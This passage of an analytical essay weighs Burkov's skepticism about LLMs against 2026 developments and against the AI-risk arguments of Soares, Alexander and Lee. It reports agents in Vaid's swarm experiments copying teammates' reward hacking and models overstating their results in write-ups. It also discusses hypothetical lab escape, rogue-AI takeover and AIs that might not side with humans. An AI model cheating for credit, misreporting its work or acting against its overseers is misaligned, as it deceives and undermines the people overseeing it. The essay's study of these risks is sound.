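Burkov told Pondering AI that people once thought ChatGPT could find answers nobody else had thought of, but that "now we understand" LLMs are limited to their training data. The clearest counterexample is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved, so no training set could have contained a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician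 just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Burkov used the term "in-distribution" to predict where LLMs would fail. People can't use it that way if they apply it only after seeing whether the model succeeded, as they would by arguing now that the problem was in-distribution because the individual steps resembled mathematics in the training data.

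The proof fits two of Burkov's other views rather well. He said that an LLM is most useful for proving a theorem if the user is an expert in the field. By Alpöge's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Burkov also said in his longer Llama 4 post that reward training works best where software can check the result, and mathematics in Lean is about as checkable as anything. Sanfilippo had made a similar point about the potential of checkable rewards. The proof has since outdated Sanfilippo's reservation that LLMs had produced nothing like move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts in 2016.

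Models did much worse on one open problem in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

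This fits Burkov's expectation that models do better when the answer is in their training data. His claim of a general limit still fails, because one new proof is enough to refute it. The narrower claim that success on one hard new problem is a poor guide to success on another has held up so far.

### Looking inside, and groups of agents

Burkov told Krohn that an LLM is a black box and that "there is nothing to look inside" when it goes wrong. Taken literally, this was already false, because Nanda and colleagues had worked out how a small network added numbers. The evidence from language models has grown since then. Nick Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative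 activations are counted separately.

A list of what each neuron does can help a developer with a faulty agent, but it doesn't explain why the agent failed in a particular case. Burkov's practical complaint, that nobody can step through an LLM's decision as they would through an ordinary program, is still mostly right.

Burkov's claims about multi-agent systems have better support. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents to study reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating instead of doing it. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent cheating, which carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor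 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Burkov's two-key safeguard works only if one person's lapse doesn't cause the other's, but Vaid's agents cheated because of a teammate's example. Rejecting bad work gave too little protection to be an easy fix. Since the experiments identified the cause of the cheating, Burkov's claim that nobody can debug a multi-agent system is too strong, though his warning about building one from unreliable agents holds.

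### Company systems and false statements

Burkov expected agents to fail quickly when working with a company's old internal software. The most striking counterexample is Spawn, a company with a game-like product. According to Spawn's account, which Willison relays, a swarm of agents changes the live code and releases new versions every hour. The agents read the error reports themselves, and about 60% of their work starts from an error in the running product.

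This is the kind of system that Burkov called a recipe for disaster, and it is apparently running a business. Spawn spends more than $3 million a month on the agents, which it puts at 30 times its payroll. That implies a payroll of only about $100,000 a month, and a firm that small probably has little of the accumulated software that Burkov had in mind. Spawn shows that agents can maintain a live product, but not that they can navigate an old corporation's network.

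Other developers are more cautious. The maintainers of SQLite, a widely used database program, don't accept code written by agents, according to a 2026 notice quoted by Willison (2026). They also require prior agreement or legal paperwork for contributions from people, so the rule is only weak evidence about the quality of agents' code.

Testing may matter more than either example. Burkov warned that developers' own tests miss what happens in real use. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the engineer Luu recommends fuzzing, in which software generates many unusual inputs to see what breaks. Luu has seen a process with heavy testing and no human review produce better code than any process that relied on review. A skeptic who tried fuzzing with Claude quickly found several kinds of bug. Fuzzing answers part of Burkov's objection, since nobody has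 to think of the inputs in advance. But it works best when software can recognize a failure, such as a crash. It would help much less with Burkov's imaginary agent that orders a BMW part for a tractor, because the order would go through without any error.

Burkov's claims about hallucination are harder to judge. He guessed how often LLMs make things up without naming a model or a set of questions, and rates depend heavily on both, so nobody can check his numbers. He also argued more broadly that a model will present a poor result as a good one. Epoch AI found this in 2026 with models far stronger than those he was describing. Both models that failed to match the human training method overstated their results in their write-ups.

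## What AI safety proponents reply, and where other skeptics stand

AI safety proponents believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that people should be working now to prevent it. Burkov doesn't appear to have debated a prominent proponent in public, though a short exchange on X or LinkedIn would be easy to miss. Nate Soares and Scott Alexander made the arguments that bear most directly on Burkov's, but they were answering skeptics in general.

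People can agree with Burkov about LLMs and still fear what comes after them. *A Bear Case*, an early 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, predicts that AI will keep progressing but that no known way of improving it will be enough to reach AGI. The post calls this view "fairly optimistic", presumably because slower progress leaves more time to prepare.

### From the limits of LLMs to the risk of extinction

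If Burkov is right, today's models lack something that a robot apocalypse would require. This makes an apocalypse unlikely only until someone builds a machine that has it. It also matters which abilities a dangerous machine needs, because a machine could lack some part of human intelligence and still do enormous harm.

Chess programs partly support Burkov's view. Each new version beats the last, yet none can do anything except play chess, so steady improvement doesn't have to end in general intelligence. LLMs might also improve unevenly for years. But the limits of chess programs didn't show what other kinds of AI would later be able to do, and a forecast about extinction has to cover those too.

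Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, Soares said he didn't know whether LLMs would become a serious danger. He compared people who ask whether LLMs will "go all the way" to someone in 2016 who doubted that AlphaGo would lead to superintelligence, and who might have been right about AlphaGo but still failed to foresee LLMs a few years later.

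### Dangerous goals without consciousness

Burkov says that agents have no real agency because their goals come from whoever wrote their instructions. Soares thinks people are confused when they assume a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. He fears a machine that is very good at achieving aims that leave no room for people. It wouldn't have to hate anyone, just as builders don't hate the ants that die under a skyscraper.

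This reply only partly answers Burkov. When Jon Krohn asked him about AGI, he mentioned consciousness but emphasized long-term planning, which people can test without deciding whether a machine is conscious. The more relevant question is how far ahead a machine has to plan to be dangerous. Wars and pandemics take months or years, so a machine wouldn't need the infinite horizon that Burkov attributes to humans.

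Soares argues that a machine could acquire a harmful goal nobody gave it because developers grow AIs rather than craft them. They write the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers to fit the training data, but they don't choose the resulting numbers or understand what most of them do. If an AI tries to escape from a lab during a test, engineers can't find a line of code that causes this and disable that line.

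Soares gave two examples of how hard it is to correct such a system. OpenAI told ChatGPT to stop flattering users, which he said largely didn't work. Elon Musk's company tried to make its chatbot Grok less "woke", after which Grok called itself Mecha-Hitler. Soares left out that OpenAI also withdrew the update behind the worst of the flattery. Developers can go back to an older version even if they can't repair the new one, at least while the AI can't stop them.

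Greenberg objected that the models had become much better behaved between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares answered with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for having children. A taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors eat well, but it later led people to buy Oreos, and people also invented birth control. An observer of early humans couldn't have told whether they cared about reproduction itself or about things that happened to go with it. Soares thinks good behavior in training is equally uninformative, because an AI would behave well whether it shared our goals or had different ones that overlapped with ours for the time being.

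The argument is a reason not to take good behavior now as a guarantee of good behavior later. But Soares goes further and treats good behavior as no evidence at all, while counting strange failures as evidence for his view. The analogy with evolution also omits an advantage developers have, which is that they can study their models, notice when they are going wrong and change what they train for, if imperfectly. Evolution could do none of this. Soares replies that retraining an AI usually replaces one set of odd drives with another, but his example, Grok, is a single case, and developers have retrained many models without such a dramatic result.

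Burkov and Soares even disagree about why LLMs make things up. Burkov thinks an LLM has no way to notice what it doesn't know. Soares suspects that learning to predict text also left it with an impulse to produce whatever a real document would look like. A legal brief with invented cases looks far more like a lawyer's work than "I don't know" does. Telling the model to play a lawyer who admits ignorance doesn't help much, because that lawyer wouldn't have written the brief.

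Burkov's test of o3-mini fits Soares's explanation slightly better, because the model detected the gap in its knowledge and something apparently overrode that. One conversation can't show which explanation is right. Soares expects developers to fix hallucination eventually, so it isn't a good example of a drive that nobody can remove.

### How soon a new method could arrive

Scott Alexander questions the skeptics' timelines in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants, for the sake of argument, that LLMs will never become AGI and that someone has to invent a new method first, then asks how long that would take.

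He lists past advances: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer, the design behind LLMs, in 2017. To estimate the wait for the next one, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Nine years after the transformer, this suggests about nine more years until an equally important advance, and 16 until one as important as deep learning.

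These are middle-of-the-range estimates, and Alexander is more interested in the chance of an early surprise. In a standard form of the rule, if the last advance came *a* years ago, the chance that the next comes within *t* years is *t* / (*a* + *t*). That chance reaches 25% in three years if *a* = 9 (3 / 12), and in a little over five years if *a* = 16. This matches Alexander's conclusion that even people who want a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years.

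The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. Someone who applied it in 1976, nine years after the 1967 entry on Alexander's list, would have got the same 25% chance of a new advance within three years, but the next entry came 34 years after 1976. The formula gave a wait that long a probability of about 21%, so the wait doesn't refute the formula, but it shows how little the formula narrows down when the next advance will come. The result also depends on which advances are on the list.

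The bigger gap between Alexander's estimate and his conclusion is that an advance as important as the transformer might not provide the planning or self-knowledge that Burkov says is missing. The formula only estimates when one such advance will arrive, so AGI would take longer if it needed two.

Alexander has reasons to expect a shorter wait than the rule suggests. The number of AI researchers has grown enormously, and AI itself may soon help them. He says developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the leading labs now have the computing power to try a new idea at full size quickly. If LLMs stopped improving, he expects the labs would need only a few months to try the proposals they already have and find one that works. This last claim is the weakest, because it assumes that one of the existing proposals is good enough.

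Burkov's point that nobody has a clear idea how to build AGI is a good reason not to believe anyone who gives a precise date, but it doesn't show that AGI is far off. Soares recalled, without being sure of the exact figure, that about two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them thought human flight was many years away.

Even a modest chance of an early breakthrough makes it hard to call the risk negligible. If, for illustration, there is a 25% chance that a new method leads to AGI within five years and a 4% chance that AGI then causes human extinction, the risk is 1%, even if LLMs contribute nothing to it. With the same 25%, the risk would fall to one in a million only if the chance of extinction after such a breakthrough were one in 250,000. Burkov has offered no argument for a chance anywhere near that low.

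Soares also argues that a long wait wouldn't be a reason to ignore the problem. He says the people who predicted in 2005 that general intelligence was at least 20 years away were right, but nobody solved the problem of controlling it in the meantime. He takes this as a reason to start immediately. It could equally mean that early work on machines nobody has designed yet isn't very productive, since MIRI spent those 20 years working on the problem.

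### What follows if nobody understands the models

Burkov told SuperDataScience that people have "zero control" over how LLMs think and make decisions. On Pondering AI, he called AI the first tool whose abilities we don't know, unlike a hammer or a screwdriver. Soares could have cited either remark to support his own case.

Burkov concludes from this that companies shouldn't rely on LLMs for important work, while Soares concludes that nobody should build a much more capable system by the same methods. A person could accept both conclusions. Burkov and Soares differ mainly in what they expect these poorly understood systems to do. Burkov expects them to make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and Soares expects a future version to succeed at something people didn't want.

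Burkov's point about the hammer weakens any reassurance he draws from the limits of LLMs. If nobody can tell what a model can do, nobody can be sure of its limits, especially if the model doesn't exist yet. Burkov can rightly answer that ignorance isn't evidence of danger, because Soares still has to show that strange goals are likely. But ignorance does rule out confident predictions of either danger or safety, and the interpretability research of 2026 hasn't yet made models transparent enough to change that.

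### Limits on what intelligence can do

Skeptics have a second argument that doesn't depend on LLMs staying weak. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes it in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book published in Understanding AI. Lee doubts that superhuman intelligence would give a machine enough power to kill everyone. But he thinks people who dismiss superhuman AI as too distant to worry about are "too complacent", so he rejects the part of the skeptical case that Burkov relies on most.

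Lee uses the book's distinction between growing and crafting to criticize its authors' claims about superintelligence. They argue that AIs are too complicated for people to predict because nobody designed them piece by piece. But they also guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Lee replies that living things also grew, through evolution, and that some are too complicated for any mind to predict from theory alone. He argues that a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time and often go wrong. He makes the same point about wars and elections.

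He also does not accept the comparison with chess, where computers have beaten the best humans for decades. Chess players can see the whole board and start with equal forces. A rogue AI would know much less about its opponents and would start out far poorer than the governments and companies it had to defeat. Brilliant scientists helped the Allies win the Second World War by building the atomic bomb and breaking codes, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge because they controlled the money, factories and armies.

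In the wartime example, Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing mostly wanted the Allies to win, so the fact that they didn't seize power doesn't show what would have happened if they had tried. The need for experiments is a better argument, but it would mainly slow a dangerous machine down. An AI that people trusted with laboratories or money could gather experience over several years, and the delay would help only if somebody noticed what it was doing.

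Lee expects that people could ask other AIs for advice against a rogue one, just as a person can draw against a chess program by using a copy of it. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest humans, and rivals to catch up within months. So he thinks the question is whether the best AI would be far smarter than humans advised by the second-best.

This plan has the same weakness as a two-key safeguard run by similar agents, because companies train their models in similar ways on similar data. The agents in Vaid's experiments also tended to copy a teammate's cheating. That doesn't show they would join a takeover, but it means people can't assume a second AI will side with humans.

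Kraus (2025) also treats the argument as unresolved in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the same book for the legal and security site Lawfare. That fairly describes the dispute with Lee, because nobody has tested how much power a superhuman machine could acquire. Kraus's view is far from the claim in the book's title, and about as far from treating extinction as science fiction.

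Commercial motives don't settle the matter either. Burkov attributed executives' optimism about agents to their interest in a higher share price, but Lee quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that things go "really really badly" at 25%. That warning is harder to explain as a sales pitch, although it does imply that the company's product will be extremely powerful.

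### Burkov and other skeptics

In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI skeptics into people who think AI is "real and dangerous" and people who think it is "fake and it sucks". In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) objected that Newton misdescribed who the skeptics are and what they believe. Burkov fits neither camp, because he finds LLMs useful and doesn't expect them to end the world.

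The table compares Burkov with Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, Lee, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. An empty cell means the person's position is unclear.

| | Are LLMs useful? | Do they lead to AGI? | Is extinction a serious risk? | Is regulation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkov | Yes, especially for experts | No, and nobody knows what will | Not soon | |
| Marcus | Yes, for some tasks | Only combined with other methods | Unlikely, but lesser catastrophes are a real danger | Yes |
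| LeCun | Yes | No, but another kind of deep learning may | No | Not for research or open models |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes | They don't see AGI as a meaningful milestone | Too speculative to justify drastic measures | Yes, mainly to limit damage |
| Lee | Yes | Unclear, but superhuman AI deserves attention now | Unlikely | |

Marcus and LeCun have similar doubts about LLMs. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun thinks the first AGI may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, and Marcus thinks it will combine deep learning with something else. They disagree sharply about regulation. Marcus told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed a new agency for AI, and in 2025 he opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. When a senator called for regulation that November after a report of hackers using AI, LeCun replied on X that people were spreading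 fear to regulate open models out of existence.

Marcus's position is consistent because he doesn't think AI has to be intelligent to be dangerous. Someone who thinks LLMs perform poorly has a good reason to want rules about what they are used for. In a 2023 essay, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", Marcus warned about mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely used. His warning is close to Burkov's fear of giving untrustworthy agents access to nuclear weapons.

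LeCun's case shows why doubts about LLMs are a poor reason to expect a long wait. In a 2024 interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, he dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity as nonsense, and he has long argued that designers can build safe objectives into future machines. But in November 2025 he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop an alternative to LLMs. If he succeeds, one of the best-known LLM skeptics will have produced the new method Alexander describes.

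Narayanan and Kapoor's style of argument is the furthest from Burkov's. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because organizations adapt slowly. Their argument doesn't depend on LLMs being weak. They want governments to make society better at withstanding accidents and misuse, and they oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. The progress of 2026 is weaker evidence against their view than against a forecast that agents won't work, because their view concerns how quickly people put AI to use.

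Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the *New Yorker*, is closer to Burkov on the technology. In his August 2025 article "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", Newport described how the gains from making models bigger had faded, much as Burkov had after Llama 4's release. He took seriously a future in which AI tools would improve only gradually, but agents have since improved much faster than that.

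Burkov's entry on extinction is based mostly on the title Adario Strange gave their interview and on what Burkov has said elsewhere about LLMs. His view of regulation is harder to guess. The Hundred Year Podcast description lists recent legal action against AI in Europe among the topics they discussed but doesn't include his opinion. His comparison with launch keys would fit a law that requires human approval for dangerous actions, but it could also just be advice to engineers.
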